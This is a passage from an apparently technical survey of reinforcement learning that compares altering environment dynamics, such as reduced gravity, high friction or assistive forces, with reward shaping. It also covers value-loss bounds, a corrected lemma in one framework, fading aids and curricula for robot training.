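The Max Planck researchers tested the idea on a physical one-legged hopping robot by mechanically adjusting its effective weight. The robot was simple enough for them to measure the reward across its possible controllers and see how it changed with the weight. With the adjustment, the robot learned more reliably and needed less initial tuning. The reward function stayed the same, but the easier dynamics changed how much reward each controller produced.

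In a simple simulation, they also found that starting the agent in states where failure was inevitable could make learning faster and more reliable. This is surprising if we expect good starting states to be close to success. The agent may still learn which actions delay failure, and those actions may prevent failure when it starts from a better state.

Altered physics is a common tool in research on robot hands, where gravity is a particular problem. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which turning an object was much easier with the hand below it, because a hand that faces downward also has to hold the object up. Drops also limit how much of a task the agent sees. If an untrained policy has a 5% chance of dropping the object on each step, only about 1 episode in 170 lasts beyond step 100.

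*ManipTrans* therefore starts training with zero gravity and high friction, so that the hands can grip firmly, and gradually returns both to realistic values. Its experiments found faster learning and more success on complex two-handed movements such as capping a pen. Later work uses similar schedules:

- *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) raises gravity from zero to 9.81 m/s² over the first 130,000 environment steps. Only then does it begin to push the robot and the object at random, to make the policy more robust.
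- *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) starts with fingertip friction coefficients between 2.5 and 3.0 and ends with values between 0.3 and 1.2. Every 10 control steps, the schedule advances by 1/2,048 if the policy completes more than 55% of its goals, and moves back by the same amount if it completes fewer than 54%.
- Kuang and colleagues combine low gravity and high friction with altered starts. Each episode begins at some moment of the recorded human motion, so the policy can practise catching an object before it has learned to throw it.

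Friction affects how hard these tasks are. In *DexEngine* (2026), halving the friction after training reduced success from 84.4% to 73.4% on one measure and from 98.4% to 95.3% on another. But this doesn't prove that learning with high friction first is useful, and the evidence on schedules is mixed. Kuang and colleagues did not test their schedule separately from the rest of their method. Mandi and colleagues rebuilt the *ManipTrans* schedule in their own training system and found no clear gain over training without a schedule. Their simulator was different, and their objects had moving parts, whereas the original experiments used rigid objects, so both results may be correct.

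Their own method is closer to the gust in the corridor. Virtual springs pull the object along its path in the demonstration, while the hands learn to follow the human's movements and make contact in the right places. Whenever the average rewards for the task, the movements and the contacts all exceed set thresholds, the program weakens the springs, until the hands move the object without help. The springs let a policy practise a whole sequence, such as lifting a box and opening its lid, before it can hold the box. Without them, a typical policy might lift the box with both hands and drop it when one hand let go to open the lid. The method clearly outperformed the alternatives in tests with six robot hands and five objects.

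### Learning without resets

Most training programs return the agent to a starting state at the end of each episode, which limits how long a bad policy can keep it in a useless place. Co-Reyes and colleagues removed these resets, so the agent learned in one unbroken run. They then tried what they call environment shaping, which made the starting state or the dynamics more helpful, and dynamism, which made the environment more random without favouring the agent's goal.

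| Task | Helpful change | Added randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting: pick up an axe and catch a deer | Some deer walk towards the agent | Deer move at random more often |
| Scavenging: find food and avoid predators | Food appears closer at first | Predators more often move at random instead of giving chase |
| Salad-making: gather and combine two ingredients | Ingredients appear closer | Ingredients appear in random places more often |
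| Factory: collect wood and metal from workers and make an axe | Workers are more likely to approach | Workers move at random more often |
| Food collector: eat green spheres and avoid red ones | Spheres appear closer | Spheres move faster |

The first four tasks take place on small grids where the agent sees only the area around it, and the fifth has a continuous state space. In the comparison with reward shaping, completing the task earned a reward of 100. All agents used the same form of deep Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. Co-Reyes and colleagues trained each type of agent with 10 random seeds and evaluated it on 100 versions of the original task, without the help or the added randomness.

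Without resets or any other help, agents often became stuck in corners or in areas without resources. In salad-making, they solved none of the evaluation tasks, while agents with resets every 200 steps solved 12%. Adding randomness to the environment raised success without resets from 0% to 70%, and agents with both randomness and resets reached 95%. Randomness can therefore partly replace resets.

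The researchers compared the helpful changes with two kinds of reward shaping. One subtracted 0.01 for each unit of distance to the next subgoal and added 1 for picking up a resource. The other gave a one-time reward of 1 for a resource and subtracted 100 for dropping it. On all five tasks, agents trained in the helpful environments performed better in the original environment than agents trained with shaped rewards, most clearly on the hunting and factory tasks.

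A hunting agent trained with the distance reward walked to the axe and then to the deer without picking up either. An agent trained with the one-time reward picked up the axe and then stood still. An agent trained in the helpful environment, where resources were nearby, completed a task in which the resources started on opposite sides of the grid. In another test with walls, agents trained with the distance reward got stuck in corners, and the helpful environment again gave the best results.

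These comparisons do not show that every shaped reward would do worse, since neither scheme was potential-based. The penalty for dropping objects also looks badly chosen, because agents in these grids combine two objects by dropping one onto the other. If the penalty applied to those drops, it cancelled the entire reward for making an axe.

Co-Reyes and colleagues measured how long a random policy took to reach its first reward on the factory task. The average was 908 steps in the original environment, 657 with added randomness and 407 with helpful workers. The standard deviations were large (480, 427 and 223, respectively), so the benefit of randomness is less certain here than that of helpful workers.

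They also measured the entropy of the states that the random policy visited, which shows how widely it spreads its time. When workers never moved at random, the entropy was 6.2, equivalent to spreading time evenly over about 500 states. When workers moved at random with probability 0.1, it was 8.4, equivalent to about 4,400 states. A deer or worker that wanders past puts the agent in a new situation even if the agent does nothing useful.

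An exploration bonus for unfamiliar states did not have the same effect, and agents with it still struggled on the factory task. The bonus can encourage an agent to look for a worker, but it does not bring the worker closer.

Increasing the randomness from a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 made the results worse, although entropy on the factory task rose slightly, to 8.6. Wide coverage is therefore not enough. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that an agent cannot learn to plan long sequences if its surroundings change too often. In the corridor, raising the chance of a slip to 0.5 would let the hovering agent wander, but the left and right actions would then have the same effect.

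Their theoretical argument for randomness is also limited. They prove, under additional conditions, that one step of the more random dynamics leaves the agent's distribution at least as close to uniform, but over many steps random movement could still carry an agent into a trap more often.

### What the case for altered dynamics assumes

The case for changing the dynamics instead of the reward is strongest when the designer knows an easier setting but not the path to the goal. For example, a designer can weaken gravity without knowing how the fingers should move. The gust is not such a case, because a designer who knows that the star is to the right could just as easily write a potential that rises to the right. Even so, the gust can free a hovering agent that follows the exact policy gradient, which no potential can do.

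The case for changing the environment is stronger when it contains states the agent cannot leave. A reward can teach a robot hand to avoid dropping an object, but once the object is on the floor, the hand cannot retrieve it, whatever the reward. The agent then loses the rest of the episode or, if the environment is never reset, possibly the rest of training. The corners in the experiments by Co-Reyes and colleagues were a milder problem, since the agent could have walked out but its policy kept it there. If a designer removes a trap completely, the agent cannot learn to avoid it, so training must eventually reintroduce it.

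Co-Reyes and colleagues add that shaped rewards often depend on information that is hard to obtain outside a simulation, such as the positions of objects. This is a good reason to prefer a lighter robot or weaker gravity, which do not require such measurements, but it does not apply to every altered environment. A designer has to know where the agent is to place food near it, and the virtual springs of Mandi and colleagues use exact object positions from the simulator. A reward function can use the same information inside a simulation.

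The designer must also be able to change the environment. Bignold and colleagues warn that this isn't always possible, and that the approach may suit simulated environments better. The hopping robot is an exception, because its designers could adjust its effective weight mechanically. For most physical robots, starting states are easier to change than physics, since a person can move the robot or the object.

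### Could a better reward do the same?

Altered dynamics can do more than make up for a badly chosen reward. An agent that learns from its own episodes has to reach states to learn about them, so it faces distribution mismatch even with a perfect reward. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), value iteration converges in a single iteration if the potential equals the optimal state value. That result does not carry over to such an agent, because value iteration is a planning method that uses known dynamics and updates every state without having to reach it.

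Reward shaping alone is enough in many ordinary cases. In the corridor, for example, closely spaced milestone bonuses or a distance penalty can stop the agent from hovering without any change to the dynamics. Such rewards fail if the next useful state is too far away or if one mistake on the way ends the attempt.

The case for both remedies is weaker when simulation takes little compute. *CycleRL* (2026) trained a simulated bicycle controller for about 700 million steps, and learning converged steadily across 10 random seeds. Without a planned curriculum, the agent first learned to balance with abrupt movements and later made them smoother.

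Changing the dynamics may also require additional rewards. At full strength, the springs used by Mandi and colleagues move the object correctly almost regardless of what the hands do, so the policy can learn little from the task reward alone. While the springs still carry the object, the policy learns what to do with the hands from additional rewards for human-like movement and contact.

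## Whether a policy learned in an altered environment works in the original one

A policy trained with springs, weak gravity or a helpful wind must eventually work in the original environment. The invariance theorem for potential-based shaping guarantees that the shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. Altered dynamics have no such guarantee, because changing where an action leads can also change which action is best.

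### An aid that reverses the best choice

In a simple example, a robot is either upright or fallen. Once fallen, it cannot get up and earns nothing more. While upright, it can use a careful gait, which earns 0.5 per step and never fails, or a fast gait, which earns 1 per step but causes a fall with probability 0.1. During training, an overhead support reduces this probability to 0.001. The table gives the value of each gait at γ = 0.99.

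| Gait | With the support | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | 91 | 9.2 |

An agent that learns perfectly with the support chooses the fast gait, which loses about 41 of the 50 it could earn in the original environment. The reward function is correct and the same in both environments, and more training with the support would not help.

The best choice switches when the probability of a fall is about 1%, so a weaker support that left the probability at 2% would not have changed the best choice. With finitely many states and actions, a small enough change to the dynamics never makes an action optimal if it was suboptimal in the original environment. But how small the change must be depends on how much the actions differ in value, which the designer rarely knows. For example, if the careful gait earned 0.096 per step, a support that reduced the risk from 10% to just 9%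 would reverse the choice.

### How much the policy can lose

The standard bound on such losses is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give both the usual version and a sharper one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most a share ε of the next-state probability differs between two environments in any state. The values of any fixed policy in the two environments then differ by at most

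γε / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much future reward a single wrong transition can lose, and the other reflects how many chances one has to occur. A policy that is optimal in the altered environment falls short of the best policy in the original by at most twice the bound, because in training the best original policy may look worse than it is and the trained policy may look better, each by up to the bound.

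For the robot, ε is 0.099 and the bound is 980, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the usual proof, which lets more than the whole probability go astray over time. Their own bound,

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

is the best possible, since they construct a pair of environments that reaches it. For the robot it gives 90.7, not far above the fast gait's actual drop of 81.8. Doubled, however, it exceeds 100 again and guarantees nothing about the trained policy. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the designer could alter only about 1 transition in 1,900. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from this tightness that better results must come from how a simulator learns, since sharper analysis will not provide them.

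ε also includes states the agent never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the difference over the states and actions the policy encounters. Bounding the loss of a trained policy also requires this average for the best policy in the original environment, and *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) proves a bound of this form. By this measure, an aid that acts for a tenth of a second is a smaller change than weak gravity, which affects every step.

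Errors in the dynamics can change the optimal values much more than errors in the reward. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) bounds the change from each kind of error. The bound scales with 1/(1 − γ) for reward errors and γ/(1 − γ)² for errors in the dynamics, which are 100 and 9,900 at a discount factor γ of 0.99. The bound for the dynamics does not grow with the number of states, unlike an earlier one.

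These bounds all describe the worst case. In the corridor, a gust that pushes the agent right on 20% of steps changes the transition probabilities enough to make the bounds useless, but walking to the star is a good policy with or without the gust.

### A training environment built around a coarse policy

Kamalaruban and colleagues instead choose a policy that is good in the original environment and build a training environment where it is the best one. An expert supplies a state abstraction, which sorts the states into groups, and a coarse policy, which assigns one action to each group. The coarse policy's value in the original environment must be within ε_V of the optimal policy's value from every starting state.

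In the corridor, the abstraction groups states only by the positions of the agent and the star. Each of the 225 groups contains 225 arrangements of the small object and the dot. The coarse policy is to walk towards the star. States in a group need not have the same rewards, so the abstraction can ignore the small object even though it gives a reward of 0.04.

The designer then builds the training environment in three steps:

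1. **Compress.** Fit a small MDP whose states are the groups, with rewards, transitions and starting states as close to the original as possible.
2. **Separate.** Alter this small MDP until the coarse policy is its only optimal policy, and the recommended action in each group is better than any other by at least a margin δ.
3. **Lift.** Return to the detailed states. Each state takes its reward from its group. An action leads to the next group with the small MDP's probability, and then to a random state within that group.

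The second step uses methods from research on attacks that tamper with a learner's environment, because teaching a policy is mathematically the same problem as forcing one on a victim.

One way to create the margin in the corridor is to subtract 0.1 from the reward for every attempt to move left, which makes moving right better by at least 0.1 in every cell. After lifting, the small object and the dot would jump to random cells at each step. The agent would still see them, but its reward would no longer depend on where they were.

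An expert who already has a good coarse policy could run it in the original environment. The framework is more useful to someone who can alter the environment but cannot control the agent directly, such as a teacher or an attacker. It also gives the agent no reason to improve on the expert, because the expert's policy is the best one in the training environment.

### What the three theorems say

The theorems bound how much a trained policy loses in the original environment. Let ε_opt be the policy's largest shortfall from optimal in the training environment, and R the largest reward in either environment. Theorem 1 covers the full construction, with a bound of

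ε_V + [R / (1 − γ)] · ε_opt / δ

A designer who can change only the rewards must keep the original transitions, which may differ from the lifted ones. Theorem 2 measures this difference by β_T, the largest sum of absolute differences in next-state probability. Theorem 3 covers a designer who can change only the dynamics, and measures the remaining reward difference by β_R, as a fraction of R. Both replace ε_opt in the formula with a larger quantity:

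| What the designer changes | Quantity that replaces ε_opt | Multiplier of β at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics (Theorem 1) | ε_opt | none |
| Rewards only (Theorem 2) | ε_opt + 2γβ_T R / (1 − γ)² | 19,800 R |
| Dynamics only (Theorem 3) | ε_opt + 2β_R R / (1 − γ) | 200 R |

Per unit of mismatch, Theorem 2 allows 99 times as much loss for dynamics as for rewards, though the two measures of mismatch can behave very differently. In the corridor, β_T is 1.99 out of a possible 2, because lifting scatters the small object and the dot over 225 arrangements. The theorem then allows a loss far greater than any agent could incur. The scattering is harmless, however, because the agent moves the same way in both versions, so the transitions between groups match exactly.

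The size of the margin δ matters only relative to ε_opt. If the designer multiplies all the training rewards by ten, both the margin and the shortfall of any given policy become ten times as large.

### A missing factor

The proofs rely on a lemma that a small example contradicts. The lemma bounds the difference in value between two policies in the same environment by R/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between their action probabilities, summed over the actions.

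An agent earns 1 per step in a good state. It can stay there or leave for a state that pays 0 for ever. If it always stays, the value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If it leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, the value is

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3

The action probabilities differ by 0.01 for each of the two actions, or 0.02 in total. The lemma therefore bounds the gap at 100 × 0.02 = 2, but the actual gap is almost 50.

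Kamalaruban and colleagues cite *Dual Policy Iteration* for this lemma, but the result there bounds the difference between the shares of discounted time that two policies spend in each state. To convert shares of time into values, we have to divide by 1 − γ once more. A correct version of the lemma has the factor

R / (2(1 − γ)²)

which allows a gap of 100 in the example. The proof also contains a smaller error. A policy that picks a wrong action with probability q differs from the coarse policy by 2q in total, whereas the paper uses q. This factor of 2 cancels the 2 in the corrected lemma, and Theorem 1 becomes

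ε_V + [R / (1 − γ)²] · ε_opt / δ

The same proofs then give Theorems 2 and 3 with an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ) on everything except ε_V. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100. If R = 1, δ = 1 and the policy is exactly optimal in training, then to guarantee a loss of at most 10 beyond ε_V, the corrected Theorem 2 requires β_T below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and Theorem 3 requires β_R below 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Theorem 1 needs the extra factor only if the transitions change. A small shortfall in training limits how often the agent makes mistakes over a whole episode. If the transitions stay the same, the agent makes mistakes equally often in the original environment, so the published constant is correct.

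A mistake that is rare in training can become frequent when the transitions change. Suppose the training environment moves the agent out of the good state after one step, whatever it does, so the agent has only one chance to leave by mistake. If it makes the mistake with 1% probability and loses δ when it does, ε_opt is 0.01δ, and the published bound allows a loss of 1. In the original environment, the agent takes the same 1% risk at every step and loses almost 50. This training environment is far from the original, but the proof never uses the requirement that the two be close.

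The correction does not affect a policy that is exactly optimal in the fully shaped environment. Such a policy loses at most ε_V, so its performance depends entirely on the quality of the expert's coarse policy.

### The corridor experiment

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the framework on the corridor game, using a basic policy gradient learner with a two-layer neural network. They compared training in the original environment, with potential-based shaping, and in their shaped environment, running each 30 times. The agents in the shaped environment did best.

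The comparison favours the new method, which started with the correct abstraction and a coarse policy that led to the star. To obtain a potential for reward shaping, the researchers trained a policy on the original task for 50,000 iterations and estimated its value from 100,000 samples. This training tended to end in hovering, and a potential estimated from a hovering policy encourages the agent to stay at the small object.

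Even with a better potential, a policy gradient learner might have stayed stuck on the small object. A fairer test would have used the same expert knowledge in a simple reward, such as a penalty for moving away from the star. It could also have included the coarse policy itself, which needs no training.

The experiment also does not show that changing the dynamics helps. In the second step of the construction, the researchers altered only the rewards of the small MDP. The new rewards could no longer depend on the small object or the noisy dot, and they favoured moving towards the star in every cell. These reward changes alone could explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of the dynamics, the researchers would have had to change only the transitions.

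Their second game, in which the agent catches falling objects, has no noisy dot. But its design has the same limitations. The potential comes from a policy trained on the original task, and the small MDP is altered only through its rewards.

The theorems do not guarantee the corridor result either, because they assume a task without a time limit. Without the 30-step limit, hovering is better than walking to the star by about 1, so ε_V alone is larger than the return from the walk.

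### Taking the aid away

Since the general bounds are so weak, designers rely on practical safeguards. The most common is to reduce the aid during training until the agent works without it. *EFGCL* (Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) compares this with unaided training on a simulated four-legged robot. Like a gymnastics coach supporting an athlete through a difficult move, the method applies an upward force to the robot's shoulders for a tenth of a second to help it jump or flip. Each time the success rate exceeds 60%, the program reduces the force by 1% of its initial strength.

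The learning algorithm learned a backflip and a sideways flip with the aid, but learned neither over 10 random seeds without it. It also learned to jump about twice as fast with the aid. The policies also worked on the physical 18 kg robot. The runs with and without the aid used the same rewards, so this is better evidence for changing the dynamics than the corridor experiment. It does not show that the aid would work better than a reward designed specifically for flips.

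The force did not need precise tuning. For the backflip, forces from 140 to 210 newtons worked, while 100 was too weak and 250 too strong. Yoneda and colleagues also found that the critic's estimates for a successful jump settled after about 200 training iterations with the aid, compared with more than 1,000 without it.

They argue that if each reduction is small, the best policy at one stage should resemble the best policy at the next. This assumption fails for the robot with two gaits. As the probability of a fall rises past 1%, the best policy switches from always using the fast gait to always using the careful one. At that point the two gaits have almost the same value, so an agent that switches late loses little reward at first. But an agent that has stopped trying the careful gait may never switch.

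Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002) proved in *ε-MDPs* that tabular Q-learning can find nearly optimal policies when the transitions keep varying within a small range. Csáji and Monostori extended the analysis to changing rewards and to changes that are bounded only in the limit. If the aid disappears, the remaining error should disappear too, provided the agent keeps trying every action and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The same would be true of a harmful change that disappeared, so these results do not show that an aid speeds up learning. They also don't cover agents that use a neural network and have stopped exploring.

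Several recent projects combine fading with limits on how much the agent can rely on the aid:

- *ZEST* (2026) applies supporting forces to a humanoid robot but never provides full support, so that the policy doesn't adapt too closely to the altered physics. Parts of a movement that the robot performs badly receive more help, and the help falls to zero once the robot follows the movement closely enough.
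- *HuMBLE* (2026) also keeps the support partial, and reduces it by a random procedure that depends on how well the robot performs.
- *FootQuery* (2026) sets a deadline. Early on, the limits on the support depend on how often the robot survives and how much help it needs. From step 72,000 at the latest, they fall to exactly zero over 168,000 steps. Halfway through, they are at 35% of their level when the withdrawal began. Penalties also discourage the policy from using the aid.

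A deadline matters because a schedule based only on success can leave the aid in place indefinitely if the agent never improves enough.

Designers can also include unaided experience in training from the start. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*, train a second agent to apply helpful forces to the robot and randomly switch off parts of them. They also gradually lower the limit on the forces and, once the robot reaches 80% of its target skill, reward using less force. On walking, dancing and backflips, the full method converged 30% faster than the baselines and reduced failure rates by more than 40%.

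How the designer mixes the two environments can matter as much as the proportion. If the support for the two-gait robot fails at random on one step in ten, the fast gait's average risk of a fall per step is 1.09%, just high enough to make the careful gait better. If instead one whole episode in ten runs without support, the fast gait still averages about 83, compared with 50 for the careful one. An agent that cannot tell which episodes have support would keep choosing the fast gait until more than half of them ran without it.

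Whatever the schedule, the designer has to test the final policy in the original environment with the aid switched off, as *FootQuery* does. This measures performance directly, without relying on worst-case bounds. If a policy completes 100 independent test episodes without a fall, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of falling is below 3% per episode. But testing one policy doesn't show whether another would do better, so the designer should also test a policy trained without the aid. For example, testing the fast gait would show that it earns only 9.2, but not that the careful gait earns 50.

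### Leaving the change in place

Some changes to the environment can be permanent. In *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018) study problems where a designer can choose the environment's dynamics as well as the agent's policy. For example, a driver can change a car's tyres or stability settings, and a city can change its traffic lights. The designer searches a set of transition models and a set of policies for the pair with the highest expected return.

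If the overhead support can stay, the agent performs in the environment where it learned, so transfer is not a problem. The fast gait is then the right choice, with a value of 91. Metelli and colleagues distinguish this case from one where the designer changes only a simulation to speed up learning. They also note that changing an environment usually costs more than changing a policy. Here, the fast gait with permanent support is better than the careful gait without it only if the support costs less than 41 in the same units.

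Their algorithm, Safe Policy-Model Iteration, improves the policy and the environment together. At each step, it considers a better policy for the current environment and a better environment for the current policy, then moves part or all of the way towards one or both. It chooses how far to move by maximising a lower bound on the improvement, which is the expected gain minus a penalty for large changes. Performance therefore never falls during learning, which matters if a bad intermediate policy could damage machinery. The algorithm assumes that the designer knows the available transition models.

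An algorithm that improves either the policy or the environment at each step may not find the best pair. Suppose the two-gait robot starts with the careful gait and no support. Adding the support gains nothing, because the careful gait never causes a fall. Switching to the fast gait without the support reduces the value from 50 to 9.2. The algorithm therefore stops at 50, although making both changes together would give 91.

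## Curricula that lead from easy environments to the target

A curriculum is an ordered or adaptive sequence of training environments that leads to the original one. It is more general than the supports in the previous section, which faded while the task stayed the same. A curriculum consists of a set of environments, a measure of their difficulty and a rule for moving on. In the corridor, the environments could differ in their starting cell, with difficulty measured by its distance to the star. The rule could move the start one cell farther from the star whenever the agent succeeds in 80% of episodes.

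*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a curriculum as a graph. Each node is an environment, and an arrow from one to another means that training in the first should make the second easier to learn. The agent moves along an arrow once its average return reaches a set level. If it does not reach that level within a set number of attempts, it abandons the path and starts another.

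A gust of constant strength is a single altered environment, but it becomes a curriculum if it weakens as the agent improves. Bignold and colleagues also describe making other changes in stages, such as starting with a few actions and adding the rest later. A reward schedule, like the one that held back the penalties for jerky robot movement, changes only how much each reward term counts. Moving the goal from stage to stage also changes the reward function, but it counts as a curriculum here because it gives the agent a complete new task each time instead of extra hints for the same one.

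### Balancing a pole in stages

*Training and Tracking in Robotics* (Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, 1985) gave an early demonstration of this kind of curriculum. A simulated cart carried a hinged pole along a short track, and the program pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force 50 times a second. The only feedback came when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. The program had mastered a task when it balanced the pole for 10,000 steps, or a little over three minutes. The table gives the average number of failures before mastery, with and without practice on easier versions.

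| Final task | Direct training | Training in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and as heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |

For the short track, the program first practised on tracks of 4.8, 4 and 3 metres. A curriculum can also bring no overall benefit, as happened with the heavy pole. A program that can already balance the light pole adapts to the heavy one with only 20 more failures, but learning to balance the light pole first adds as many failures as it saves.

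Counting failures also understates how much training the staged approach took. Every stage ended with a successful run of 10,000 steps, so the three easier tracks added 30,000 steps that do not appear in the table.

Selfridge and colleagues explain the benefit of easier tasks by the "mesa phenomenon", their term for the plateaus that a pass-or-fail signal creates. Easier tasks can lead the learner to a better region even if the designer doesn't know where it is.

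### Working backwards from the goal

The corridor curriculum above moves the start away from the goal. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, traces this idea to "learning from easy missions", a method that Asada and colleagues used with robots in the 1990s. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an algorithm that finds the starting states itself:

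1. Begin with a list that contains one state where the task is complete, such as a key turned in its lock.
2. Pick states from the list, take up to 50 random actions from each, and add every state along the way. Continue until there are 10,000 states, then draw 200 of them as new starts.
3. Add 100 starts that were useful earlier in training.
4. Train the policy for a few updates with episodes from these 300 starts.
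5. Keep the starts from which the agent succeeded in 10% to 90% of episodes, and return to step 2.

Random actions are better here than random changes to the state, because a small change to a robot arm's joint angles could put its hand inside a solid object, whereas any state the arm reaches by moving is physically possible.

The method requires one known goal state and a simulator or robot that can start in any state. Random actions must also be able to lead from the goal back to the original starts. The method could not teach a robot to crack an egg, because no movement turns a cracked egg back into a whole one.

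Florensa and colleagues tested the algorithm on two mazes and on two tasks in which a simulated arm with seven joints had to slide a ring down a tight peg or insert and turn a key. When training episodes began at random throughout the area around the goal, the arm learned to succeed from only about 10% of starts with the ring and 2% with the key. In most of the successful ring starts, the ring was already on the peg. The reverse curriculum taught the arm to succeed from a wide range of distant starts.

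This result qualifies the earlier finding that uniform starts nearly remove the distribution mismatch in the corridor, which has only 14 places to start. With seven joints, few random starts are close enough to the goal for an untrained agent to succeed.

The selection in step 5 contributed to the gain. When the researchers kept all the starts, agents learned more slowly, though still faster than with uniform starts. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference to the ring task, but it clearly harmed the key task by leading the arm into a local optimum.

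The region of starts grows from the goal in every direction, including away from where the task begins. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore grows two regions and steers them towards each other. It trains the agent to reach the goal from increasingly distant starts, and to reach increasingly distant intermediate goals from the original starts. In open space with seven dimensions, two regions that meet halfway together have only 1/64 of the volume of one region that covers the whole distance.

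### Why intermediate difficulty helps

The limits of 10% and 90% have a simple justification. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds from a given start with probability p. The learner has something to compare only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Two attempts from the same start have different outcomes with probability

2p(1 − p)

This is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 2% at p = 0.01.

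The policy gradient leads to the same conclusion. Let R be the outcome of an episode and Ψ the sum of the directions ψ(s, a) over its steps, as in the REINFORCE update. Since Ψ averages to zero, we can subtract p from the outcome without changing the gradient, which is then the average of (R − p)Ψ. The variance of R is p(1 − p), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

size of the gradient ≤ √(p(1 − p)) · √E[|Ψ|²]

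The first factor is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. If a single choice between two actions decides the episode, the slope with respect to the difference between their softmax parameters is exactly p(1 − p).

But this is only an upper limit. If a coin flip decides the episode, p is 0.5, but the agent has nothing to learn. A start can also have the right difficulty and still teach a skill that the original task does not need.

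In the corridor, an untrained agent reaches the star in 15% to 86% of episodes when it starts from cells 6 to 13, and in just under 10% when it starts from cell 5. The rule would therefore begin with cells 6 to 13, which are exactly the cells beyond the small object and its immediate surroundings. Once the agent has learned to go right from all of them, stepping right from cell 5 leads to the star and a return of about 0.92, while turning back to hover gives about 0.52.

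Moving the start also has an advantage over the growing corridor suggested in the first section. A tabular learner keeps separate values for each position of the star. Growing the corridor by one cell moves the star, so every entry the learner needs is new. The shorter corridors help only if the learner can generalise, for example because it observes the distance to the star. If only the start moves, the same table entries remain valid.

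### What theory can promise

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves that a sequence of tasks with different goals can make learning more efficient. The learner starts each new task with the policy it learned for the previous one. Some episodes start in states that this policy visits, and the rest start as in the original environment. This reduces the distribution mismatch, because a good policy for the new task visits mostly the same states.

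For an environment with S states, an earlier guarantee for their type of policy gradient learner required a number of updates of the order of S to the power 2S³. With only ten states, that is 10²⁰⁰⁰. With K tasks in sequence, the new guarantee requires about K · S updates, each using about S³ samples. It rests on several assumptions:

- The dynamics are the same in every task, and only the rewards differ.
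- Neighbouring tasks differ by no more than about 1/S².
- The learner already has a nearly optimal policy for the first task. This can be easy to arrange, for example by placing the first goal at the start.
- The original starting distribution gives every state some probability.

The second assumption is demanding. If each step covers at most about 1/S² of the way, the sequence needs about S² tasks, or 10,000 for an environment with 100 states. The total is still polynomial, but a designer is unlikely to build such a sequence by hand. The proof also compares two upper limits, so it does not show that direct training takes as long as the earlier guarantee allows.

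In their experiments, Li and colleagues used far fewer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze towards a goal, which moved further along a path each time the robot did well enough. In one setting, the robot covered 82% of the path in three million steps when the goal moved by 1/24 of the path's length at a time, but only 38% when it moved by 1/12. In another setting, the figures were 40% and 36%, so moving the goal by smaller amounts doesn't always help much. Without a curriculum, the robot could not reach the final goal.

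Curricula made less difference where the reward already guided the agent at every step. A two-legged walker that had to reach a target speed received a reward of about 4,200 after a million steps of direct training and about 4,000 with a plain curriculum, a difference within the margin of error.

Which tasks are included may also matter more than their order. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024) argues that if some curriculum over M tasks succeeds with C samples, a learner that trains on all of them together needs at most about M² · C. The learner uses the policies from some tasks to explore the others, so it finds the useful sequences without being given them. With six tasks, it would need up to about 36 times as many samples as the curriculum.

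Theoretical results for language model training are similar. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that a curriculum can reduce complexity from exponential to polynomial. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) obtains a better guarantee for the easy-to-hard order only under specific conditions.

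### A family of burning forests

Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, use a program to build the easier environments. A fire engine has to cross an 8-by-8 grid of tiles from one corner to the other. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a one-time reward of 1 for visiting a water source. Driving into a burning tile gives −1 and ends the episode. A step through vegetation gives −0.1, and a step on a road gives 0.

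The program started from the hardest forest, E6, and replaced tiles at random to create five others, E1 to E5. It favoured sets with a wide spread of difficulty, defined as the share of shortest routes blocked by fire. A tabular Q-learner then trained for 50,000 steps in each forest.

| Training | Total steps | Success in E6 |
|---|---|---|
| E6 only | 300,000 | 0% |
| E1 to E6 | 300,000 | 100% |
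| E2 to E6 | 250,000 | 100% |
| E3 to E6 | 200,000 | 100% |
| E4 to E6 | 150,000 | 100% |
| E5 and E6 | 100,000 | 0% |

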